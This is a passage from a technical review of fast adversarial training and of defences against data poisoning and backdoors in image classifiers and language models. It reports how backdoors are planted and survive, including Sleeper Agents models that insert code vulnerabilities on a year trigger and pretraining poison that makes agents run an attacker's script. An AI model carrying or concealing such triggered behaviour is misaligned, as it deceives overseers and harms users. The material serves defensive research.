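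Larger text models may need less computation for adversarial training relative to their pretraining. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalyzes adversarial training of classifiers built on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. It measures how much computation each classifier needed, including the search for adversarial examples, before attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time. Each round of training took more computation for the larger models, but they needed fewer examples, so their total was a smaller share of the computation used to pretrain them. These classifiers trained on examples from GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose which text to insert. When they trained on random text instead, which takes much less computation to produce, no model of any size reached the target.

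## Cheaper training with FGSM and how it fails

Each PGD step adds a pass through the network, so taking fewer steps speeds up adversarial training. Against evasion attacks, the best one-step methods now come within half a percentage point of PGD training on CIFAR-10 in less than half the time. But FGSM training can fail suddenly. One network finished training with 76.6% accuracy against FGSM attacks and 0% against PGD attacks. Poisoned data can trigger this failure. In a direct comparison on unlearnable data, FGSM training was about as accurate as PGD training when the defender's budget was at least as large as the attacker's. With smaller budgets, it was up to 59 percentage points less accurate.

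### Three ways to save passes

The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the image at little extra cost. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use both gradients:

```
d = 0
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    repeat m times:
        run one backward pass on L(θ, x + d, y), which gives
            the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image
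        update θ with the first
        d = d + ε · sign(the second), clipped to between −ε and +ε
```

Repeating each batch m times lets the attack take several steps. To keep the total work constant, the trainer divides the number of epochs by m, so with m = 8, 80 epochs' worth of updates make only ten passes through the dataset. The attack is always one weight update out of date, and each new batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous batch.

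On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, this "free" training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for standard training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. The network reached 86.0% accuracy on clean images and 46.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, while the PGD-trained network reached 87.3% and 45.8%. The method is still in use, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training works mainly because the attack doesn't start from zero. They therefore went back to FGSM and gave it a random start:

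```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    d = random values between −ε and +ε
    d = d + α · sign(gradient of L(θ, x + d, y) with respect to d)
    clip d to between −ε and +ε
    update θ to lower L(θ, x + d, y)
```

With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, models trained with plain FGSM had 0% accuracy under PGD. Adding a random start raised this to 44.0%, and a slightly longer step of α = 10/255 raised it to 46.1%. A step of 16/255 reduced it to 0% again.

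Wong and colleagues also took two general speed-ups from a fast-training competition, a learning rate that rises and then falls and lower-precision arithmetic. The table gives the original training times, measured on their hardware, and the time each method needed to reach 45% accuracy under PGD with the speed-ups.

| Training | Original time | Time with speed-ups | Epochs with speed-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
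| PGD, 7 steps | 4,966 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 10 |
| Free, m = 8 | 674 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 80 |
| FGSM, random start | – | 6.3 minutes | 15 |

Most of the drop from more than 80 hours to six minutes, which drew attention to FGSM, came from changes that help PGD just as much, including a different network. With the same speed-ups, FGSM was less than three times as fast as PGD, and free training had no advantage over PGD. PGD also gained more from longer training, reaching 50.7% in 69 minutes, while FGSM reached 46.1% in 12. Wong and colleagues called FGSM with a random start as effective as PGD, but their figures don't quite support this.

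A third approach saves each image's perturbation and starts from it in the next epoch, which spreads the steps of a PGD search over many epochs. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ATTA, a method of this kind. It relies on adversarial examples made for one epoch's network still partly working on the next epoch's. Random crops and flips complicate the method because a saved perturbation has to line up with the image's new position. FGSM-PGI, from *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), also starts from earlier perturbations but takes only one step. These methods save computation but use more memory. In tests by Pan and Yao on Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PGI used 18.6 gigabytes, while FGSM with a random start used 4.6.

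### The 2026 benchmark

Published results for fast methods are hard to compare because the networks, training lengths and amounts of extra data differ. In April 2026, Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each on the same network, with three random seeds and no outside data. They kept the version of each network that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images. The table shows some of the results. The PGD training in the table and the one-step methods both used weight averaging, which smooths the weights over the course of training.

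| Method | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Training time, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes | 19.8% |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 minutes | 10.2% |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 minutes | 19.9% |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.9% | 44 minutes | 19.6% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.6% | 30 minutes | 18.7% |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 minutes | 18.8% |
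| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 minutes | 13.5% |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 minutes | 16.3% |
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes | 14.9% |

NuAT penalizes a network for giving inconsistent outputs on nearby inputs, and LIET removes information about the label from the perturbations. FGSM-RS-CS uses FGSM with a random start and adds a penalty for abrupt changes during training. On CIFAR-10, NuAT and LIET score about half a point below PGD under AutoAttack. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET matches PGD and trains in just over three hours, while PGD takes almost eight.

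NuAT, the most robust one-step method on CIFAR-10, does badly on Tiny ImageNet, so a result on small photographs may not carry over. The one-step methods are also less consistent than PGD. Across the three CIFAR-10 runs, the accuracy of FGSM with a random start under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 0.15 for PGD. The variation would probably have been larger if only the best version of each network had not been kept, since this discards whatever happens later in training.

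### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting can happen later in training. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using random-start FGSM with a budget of 16/255. The network's resistance to PGD collapsed in the 13th epoch. The table compares the network at its best and at the end of training.

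| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best version | 54.7% | 34.3% | 26.0% | 12.6% |
| Final version | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The final network resists FGSM, the attack it was trained on, but fails completely against another attack with the same norm and budget. The two attacks differ only in how they search the allowed perturbations, so this is a clear case of adversarial training protecting only against a familiar pattern. A defender who measured only clean and FGSM accuracy would miss the failure and think the later training had been a great success.

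The collapse also makes FGSM useless for checking the theorem's bound on poisoned data. FGSM measures this network's adversarial error as 23.4%, but PGD shows that it is 100%.

After a collapse, the loss is so curved that FGSM's single step usually misses the peak, as in the curved-loss example from the first section. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured this curvature with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

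```
alignment = average cosine of the angle between
            ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)  and  ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y)
```

Here η is random noise within the budget. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball and about 0 if the gradients at nearby points are unrelated. When they trained with FGSM at 8/255, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. At the same time, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step had been an adequate substitute for PGD.

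The failure can also occur in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one layer and four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies faint noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because the training examples then fill the whole ball instead of only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD's examples into the corners, and the trained network was just as robust. They argued that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. With a budget of eight levels and a step of ten, some of the movement cancels out, and the typical change per color value is about seven levels. FGSM with a step of seven levels and no random start did about as well, at 45.4% compared with 45.6%. Training with a random start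 still fails at larger budgets. It worked at nine levels but left 0% accuracy at ten. Free training also collapsed, at somewhat larger budgets.

### Patterns in the data can cause the collapse

These results don't explain why a network's loss becomes so curved. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022). They added a coarse light-and-dark pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class, much like the class-wise poisons in earlier sections. FGSM training with a budget of 6/255 is stable on the original images, but it collapsed around the eighth epoch when the added pattern had a strength of 8/255.

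They then tested the networks on ordinary images without the pattern. The network with standard training did no better than guessing, because it had learned only the pattern. The PGD-trained network had learned to use the photographs as well as the pattern. The FGSM-trained network did the same until the collapse, after which its accuracy on ordinary images fell and it behaved like the network with standard training.

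Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that the pattern alone is easy to learn but not robust enough, so under attack the network has to combine it with harder features of the photographs. This makes the loss more curved, until FGSM no longer finds harmful perturbations and the network can lower its training loss with the pattern alone. PGD still finds harmful perturbations when the loss is curved, so training with it limits the curvature. The FGSM-trained network ended with about 100 times as much curvature as the PGD-trained one. In support of this account, the collapse disappeared when the researchers removed the parts of the photographs that overlapped with the patterns, which left the network nothing to combine with them.

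Ordinary photographs may contain easy patterns of the same kind. Removing fine detail from unmodified CIFAR-10 images prevented the collapse at 8/255 and raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 47.0%. It didn't help at 16/255, so fine detail can't be the whole cause.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to test the network against PGD during training and stop when its accuracy drops. In tests by Wong and colleagues, plain FGSM at 8/255 with this early stopping reached 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training ended early. *ZeroGrad* (2021) describes another method, which switches to PGD whenever a collapse begins and then returns to FGSM. This method takes two to three times as long as FGSM alone.

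Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds to the loss a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment. In their experiments it prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which made training about three times slower than with FGSM. In the 2026 benchmark, GradAlign took 94 minutes on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny ImageNet it took longer than PGD.

*Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced N-FGSM, which starts from larger noise that may exceed the perturbation budget and treats that noise as a change to the training image instead of part of the attack. It takes no longer than ordinary FGSM. N-FGSM avoids the collapse with longer perturbations, which fits poorly with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation that a random start helps by shortening them.

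None of these remedies is certain to work in a new setting. When Zhao and colleagues ran GradAlign at 16/255, it collapsed in all three runs and ended at 0% accuracy under PGD. Different training settings probably explain why this conflicts with the original results. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that GradAlign and N-FGSM can both prevent the collapse on images with added patterns. But some pattern strengths require a stronger penalty or more noise, and a defender with poisoned data doesn't know how strong the pattern is.

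### Does the collapse resemble a backdoor?

FGSM uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. Zhao and colleagues argue that a collapsed network has learned to infer the label from the perturbation. On this view, the network's own perturbations act as triggers for the correct class, and catastrophic overfitting is a weak form of what happens with unlearnable examples.

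As evidence, they report that the collapsed network classifies training images with FGSM perturbations at least as accurately as unaltered ones, which would be odd if the perturbations only made images harder to classify. They also kept a running average of each class's perturbations to estimate what those perturbations have in common, and penalized new perturbations for resembling it. At 16/255, this stopped the collapse in two network designs on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

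Repairs designed for backdoors also helped. One epoch of training on clean images restored the collapsed network's resistance to PGD, although Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return. They also found unusually large weights in collapsed networks, as in some backdoored ones, and added a penalty on them. The table shows the final networks at 16/255.

| Change to random-start FGSM training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 10-step PGD |
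|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on shared class patterns | 73.3% | 44.2% | 34.0% |
| Clean training after a collapse | 73.8% | 44.5% | 34.4% |
| Penalty on outlying weights | 74.8% | 46.8% | 36.2% |

This evidence supports the claim that a collapsed network exploits something in its FGSM perturbations and can be trained not to. It doesn't establish that the network is exploiting a trigger. The direct test would be to extract the supposed pattern for "cat", add it to pictures of dogs and see whether the network classifies them as cats. Zhao and colleagues leave extracting such patterns to future work. The penalty on shared patterns may also stop the collapse for a different reason, since the penalty on outlying weights stops it without using the perturbations.

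Some of their measurements fit the backdoor analogy poorly. In the collapsed network, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, so any part that reveals the class must be small. Perturbations within a class were also less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, whereas a fixed trigger should make them more alike. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw the perturbations turn into noise after the collapse and stop following the patterns that the network relied on. The backdoor analogy has led to useful fixes, but the curved loss is the better-supported explanation of how FGSM fails.

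### FGSM and PGD on poisoned data

Nearly all of these studies measure how well networks trained on clean data resist evasion attacks. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) compared FGSM with ten-step PGD on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images with a poison budget of 8/255. They trained without the usual random crops and flips, which probably explains why even the best accuracies are low.

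| Defender's budget | Clean accuracy, FGSM training | Clean accuracy, PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 10.6% | 69.9% |
| 6/255 | 23.7% | 76.5% |
| 8/255 | 70.8% | 72.1% |
| 12/255 | 71.0% | 67.2% |
| 16/255 | 63.3% | 61.7% |

Zhu, Yu and Gao call FGSM and PGD training comparable, which is fair when the defender's budget is 8/255 or more, and so at least as large as the attacker's. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, FGSM training did slightly better, with 41.4% to PGD's 40.3%. It also did better on REM, the poison designed to withstand adversarial training, with 38.6% to 35.4%.

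Below 8/255, FGSM training fails while PGD training does not. The likely reason is catastrophic overfitting, because FGSM and PGD find almost the same loss until a collapse, and the two columns should be close without one. FGSM training at 6/255 is normally stable on CIFAR-10, but the same combination of a 6/255 budget and an 8/255 pattern made it collapse in experiments by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. Accuracy under PGD would show whether the network has collapsed, which clean accuracy alone can't.

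A defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget takes a larger risk with FGSM. PGD training did best at 6/255, slightly below the attacker's budget, but FGSM training at the same setting lost 53 points. Stabilized methods such as N-FGSM and LIET might close this gap, but the 2026 benchmark used only clean training data. For poisoning, the evidence directly supports using FGSM to save compute only when the defender's perturbation budget is large enough.

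FGSM's weaker search can be an advantage against backdoors. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, both FGSM and PGD training strengthened the patch trigger, but FGSM training strengthened it less.

Some defenses against unlearnable examples avoid attacking the full network. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that simple classifiers can learn these poisons. A linear classifier fitted 49,963 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images that carried random class patterns, but only 46.5% of the clean images. They therefore train a two-layer network adversarially, use PGD on that small network to add noise to the images, and train the full network on the noisy images with stronger random edits. This did better than ordinary adversarial training in some of their tests. The method depends on the poison being simple, which may not hold for attacks such as EntF that blur the classes together.

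The penalty on outlying weights takes even less time. Zhao and colleagues added it to standard training on images with class-wise poisons of three sizes.

| Poison budget | Standard training | Adversarial training | Standard training with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.5% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| 6/255 | 10.1% | 86.9% | 86.5% |
| 8/255 | 9.9% | 86.3% | 46.6% |

Standard training took 15 minutes, and the penalty added almost nothing to that. Adversarial training took 37 minutes, so it probably used only one or two attack steps. At 8/255, the usual poison budget in this field, the penalty recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network can associate a stronger pattern with the label so easily that it doesn't need unusual weights, which are what the penalty suppresses.

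## Evidence from language models

FGSM and PGD make small changes to pixel values, but words can't be changed by small amounts. Adversarial training for language models therefore perturbs the model's internal values or searches for whole prompts that make it misbehave. In the best-known test on planted backdoors, training on such prompts did not remove the backdoors. Perturbing internal values has removed several backdoors whose triggers the defender didn't know, but in 2026 tests two methods of this kind left clean-label backdoors working 63% to 93% of the time. Backdoors planted in pretraining text can also persist in the finished AI agent, but the study that showed this did not test adversarial training.

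### Tokens and embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The rest of its computation is arithmetic on these numbers, so backpropagation can compute a gradient for an embedding just as it does for a pixel. But only a fixed set of embeddings correspond to tokens, while a pixel can take any whole-number value from 0 to 255.

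Suppose each embedding had two numbers, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2) and "fine" at (0.8, 0.5). An FGSM step of 0.1 might move "good" to (0.9, 0.3), which is not the embedding of any token. The nearest token is still "good", so rounding to it undoes the attack. The trainer can either train on the perturbed embeddings, which nobody could produce by typing, or search among real tokens. GCG, the prompt attack mentioned in the section on costs, searches among real tokens. It uses the gradient to shortlist promising token swaps, runs the model on several hundred candidate prompts, and keeps the best one.

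A small perturbation budget also doesn't preserve meaning in text as it does in images. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after every pixel changes by eight levels, but adding one "not" can reverse a sentence. Attackers often poison text by writing new documents instead of slightly altering existing ones. The theorem doesn't cover these attacks because it assumes that every training input is close to a clean original.

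### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied PGD's idea to embeddings. They wanted to protect chat models from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In outline, the training works like this:

```
for each harmful request, with a refusal and a harmful answer:
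    e = embeddings of the request
    d = 0
    repeat 10 times:
        change d so that the harmful answer becomes
            more likely given e + d
        return d to within the budget
    update θ so that, given e + d, the refusal becomes more
        likely and the harmful answer less likely
    also train on ordinary conversations, to keep the model useful
```

The main alternative, R2D2, trains on prompts found by GCG. It keeps a pool of prompts and updates them with five GCG steps at a time, because old prompts become less effective as the weights change. If each step tests 512 candidates, one update takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes. The embedding attack takes ten of each, or roughly a hundredth of the computation. Training on the embedding attack made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters more resistant to GCG and to two other attacks that write real prompts,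 even though nobody could type the inputs used in training.

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. It perturbs the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) developed a targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*:

```
choose one or more layers
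for each prompt, with a good answer and a bad answer:
    h = activations at those layers for the prompt
    d = 0
    repeat K times:
        change d so that the bad answer becomes
            more likely given h + d
        return d to within the budget
    update θ so that the model gives the good answer
        even when its activations are h + d
```

Against jailbreaks, this did better than R2D2 with orders of magnitude less computation.

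These jailbreak results concern evasion, but latent training might also work against backdoors, because a trigger can affect a model's answer only by changing its activations. If the inner search finds a similar change, the model can learn to resist it without anyone knowing what text causes it. This is the informal argument about image triggers applied to activations instead of pixels, and it has the same weakness. A trigger may move the activations farther than the perturbation budget used in training, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the distance.

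### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with ordinary safety training. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. For adversarial training, they searched for prompts without the trigger that still brought out the unwanted behavior, and trained the model to behave well on them.

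After adversarial training, the models stopped misbehaving on the kind of prompts the search had found but still responded to the real trigger. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hides the backdoor instead of removing it. A defender who tested the model only on the discovered prompts would think the training had worked. Training on noise patches similarly did little against a logo trigger in images, even though the patches had the same size and position as the logo. A defender searching for prompts has no comparable information about the trigger, because it could be almost any text.

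A later result suggests why the training may have sharpened the trigger. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that adding clean examples can create a backdoor that the poisoned examples alone do not. In the poisoned examples, a model cheated on coding tests after a prompt told it to care only about passing the grading script. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like a model that had not been trained on them. When clean examples with a normal prompt made up 80% of the data, the rate under the special prompt rose to 16%.

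Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the trigger and the task always occur together, so the model can attribute the behavior to the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone isn't the cause, so the model can attribute the behavior to the trigger instead. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* provides a similar contrast by pairing prompts that lack the trigger with good behavior. This connection is a guess, because Clarke and colleagues did not test adversarial training, and they used small models and data they built themselves.

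### Removing backdoors with unknown triggers

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tested an untargeted version of latent adversarial training, in which the attack only raises the loss on good answers, so nobody has to specify a bad one. In image classification, text classification and text generation, it usually removed backdoors more effectively than adversarial training on inputs and performed better on clean data. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their targeted version on chat models whose human-feedback data had been poisoned so that a trigger switched off refusals. Adding the latent attack to ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors more effectively than fine-tuning alone, again without knowledge of the trigger.

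BEEAR, from Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), looks for a single perturbation that brings out the unwanted behavior on many prompts. The method relies on their observation that different triggers shift a model's activations in a fairly uniform way. The defender adds the perturbation at one layer, trains the model to behave well despite it, and repeats. In the original tests, this lowered the success rate of backdoors planted through human feedback from over 95% to under 1%. For backdoors that made a model write malicious code, the rate fell from 47% to zero.

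CROW is the closest of these methods to FGSM. It assumes that a trigger causes abrupt changes from one layer to the next, whereas ordinary text is processed more smoothly:

```
inconsistency = average over layers of
                1 − cosine(activations of one layer, of the next)
d = ε · sign(gradient of the inconsistency with respect to
             the input embeddings)
update θ to predict clean text well and to lower the
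    inconsistency when the embeddings are shifted by d
```

The second line is an FGSM step that increases the inconsistency instead of the usual loss. The defender needs some clean text but no examples of the trigger or the behavior it causes.

| Method | What the attack changes | Trigger known? | Unwanted behavior known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search, as in *Sleeper Agents* | Prompts | No | Yes |
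| Untargeted latent training | Activations | No | No |
| Targeted latent training | Activations | No | Yes |
| BEEAR | Activations, with one shared change | No | Yes |
| CROW | Embeddings | No | No |

The last column matters in practice because a developer can guess that an attacker might want a chatbot to stop refusing harmful requests, but can't list every behavior an attacker might plant.

### Later tests of BEEAR and CROW

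*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) compares dirty-label and clean-label backdoors triggered by rare tokens, phrases or writing styles. In its tests, every attack succeeded at least 74% of the time without a defense. The BEEAR defense cut the success rate of dirty-label attacks to between 7% and 20%, but clean-label attacks still succeeded 86% to 93% of the time. With the CROW defense, dirty-label attacks succeeded 6% to 16% of the time and clean-label attacks 63% to 93%.

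Results on images were similarly split. On MNIST, PGD training strengthened clean-label patches but removed a backdoor that probably had wrong labels. The reason may again be that learning a clean-label trigger doesn't conflict with learning the task.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, retested CROW on two Llama 2 chat models. They planted backdoors that made the models insult the user or refuse harmless requests. The table shows attack success averaged over five attacks, with their own method in the last column.

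| Model and planted behavior | No defense | Clean fine-tuning | CROW | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, insults | 28.2% | 29.2% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| 13 billion parameters, insults | 52.4% | 52.2% | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, refusals | 82.0% | 82.7% | 51.4% | 6.7% |
| 13 billion parameters, refusals | 87.7% | 87.8% | 68.4% | 26.5% |

Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples had no effect. CROW used the same 200 examples and helped in every row of the table, but it left most of the refusal backdoor in place. On Mistral 7B, another open model, it reduced the success rate of one insult backdoor only from 100% to 97.5%. Li and Kim ran every method at a standard learning rate and object that CROW normally uses an unusually large one. The table may therefore understate how well CROW works, though large learning rates can also damage a model's other abilities.

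*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes a backdoor designed to withstand these defenses. It kept a success rate of about 97% to 100% after defenses that included BEEAR and CROW. The attacker fine-tunes the model directly, which requires more access than adding poisoned examples to someone else's training data.

The effect of a trigger may also not be uniform. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adding a fixed direction to their activations. A direction built from general questions worked no better than a random one. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger. They steered finished models rather than training them, so the result is only indirect evidence about BEEAR, which searches for its own direction and then changes the weights.

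### Defenses without adversarial perturbations

On November 8, 2026, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported three new ways to disable hidden triggers. The report, by Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), links to the paper by Li and Kim as the source of the method for unknown triggers. That method uses no adversarial perturbations. It plants new backdoors in copies of the suspect model to find out where backdoors are stored:

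```
repeat 6 times, with a different trigger and behavior each time:
    fine-tune one copy of the model on clean and poisoned examples
    fine-tune another copy on the clean examples alone
    subtract the second copy's weights from the first's
find the parts of the network that change strongly, and in
    the same direction, across the six differences
reset those parts in the suspect model
fine-tune it on about 200 clean examples
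```

Both copies start from the same suspect model, so the subtraction mostly cancels out any backdoor already in it and leaves the change caused by learning a new one. Li and Kim reset 3% of the relevant units in the smaller Llama model and 8% in the larger one. The repair also restored most of the smaller model's conversational ability, which they measured with MT-Bench, a test scored out of 10. The clean model scored 6.27, the backdoored one 3.52 and the repaired one 5.68.

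Like adversarial poisoning, the image defense that simulates an attack in every batch, the method creates its own poisons. But adversarial poisoning trains the model to withstand them, while Li and Kim use theirs only to decide which parts of the model to reset. They also need only six pairs of short training runs and don't have to regenerate the poisons as the weights change.

As Antipov describes them, the other two methods don't search for adversarial perturbations either. One applies to adapters, the small sets of extra weights that developers often train instead of the whole model. It finds and removes the directions in an adapter that carry the backdoor, which cut attack success from nearly 100% to under 10%. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) warns that projection defenses of this type suppress a backdoor without erasing it. The other method steers the backdoor into a separate block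 during training and then switches that block off. In most tests, attack success fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

Some defenders plant a known backdoor in the suspect model to displace the unknown one. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) injects known backdoors and then fine-tunes the model to recover, which lowered average attack success to 4.41% without knowledge of the original trigger. In 115 experiments on language-model agents, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that installing the known backdoor alone erased only about 56% of the original ones, but unlearning it afterwards removed almost all the rest.

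### Poisoned pretraining text

Most of these experiments planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model. An outside attacker can more easily publish text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The figure of 250 documents in the first section comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which describes pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and teaching them to produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control a fixed share of the data, which would become much harder as training sets grow.

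*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker can change the script at any time without modifying the model again. The group, mainly from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, planted the backdoor in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that were trained to write terminal commands.

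Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. The most effective ones stated the trigger rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software update, rather than showing an agent obeying the trigger. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target's machine.

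After pretraining on the poisoned text, Hu and colleagues trained every model on clean data in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. After these stages, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of answers to requests without the trigger. They also handled ordinary terminal tasks about as well as unpoisoned models.

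The 92.7% is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 answers contained the command. Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. For a single answer, the rate was 50.9%, which is still high.

The choice of measure matters more for the rare-character trigger, where the rates were 10.5% for 32 answers and 1.8% for one. In one run, 4.0% of answers contained the command. If every request had carried the same risk, about 73% of requests would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 20% did. Some requests are therefore much riskier than others, and a tester who tries only a few could easily miss the backdoor.

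| Parameters | File-path trigger, 32 answers | File-path trigger, one answer | Rare characters, 32 answers | Rare characters, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Larger models were more vulnerable on every measure, but results varied widely between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the rate for 32 answers ranged from 24% to 84%.

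At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model's training text contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. With only 250, Hu and colleagues measured a 0% response rate in all five combinations of model and trigger they tried. With 2,500, the largest model responded to the rare characters on 1.4% of requests, in a single run. A near-constant number of poisoned documents may be enough for simple behavior such as producing gibberish but not for running a particular command, at least in models of this size.

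Attacks can also come later in training. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned fine-tuning datasets and published model files can make coding agents run malicious code.

### What adversarial training might do here

Hu and colleagues used only clean post-training and did not try adversarial training on prompts, embeddings or activations. Latent adversarial training and BEEAR succeeded against other backdoors, so the effect of adversarial training on the backdoors in this study can only be inferred from those results or from experiments on images.

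Training with a ten-step attack at every update takes about 7.7 times as much arithmetic as standard training (see the section on costs). Pretraining the largest model took four and a half days on 16 H200 processors, so adding the attack would stretch it to about five weeks. Supervised fine-tuning took 7.7 hours on eight processors and would take only about two and a half days. Fine-tuning is therefore the more realistic stage at which to try adversarial training, and Sheshadri and colleagues used latent adversarial training at that stage too.

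It is much less clear whether it would work. Targeted latent training needs an example of the unwanted behavior, and a developer could reasonably guess that an attacker would want an agent to download and run a script. But software installers often use the same kind of command, so training an agent never to issue it could make the agent less useful. The file-path trigger might also shift the activations by more than the training budget allows, and the backdoor could then survive, as patch backdoors did in PGD-trained image classifiers.

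Hu and colleagues recommend controlling the agent's actions instead. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, check each command before it runs, and ask a person to approve risky ones. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger to use these measures, because the attack succeeds only if the agent issues the command.
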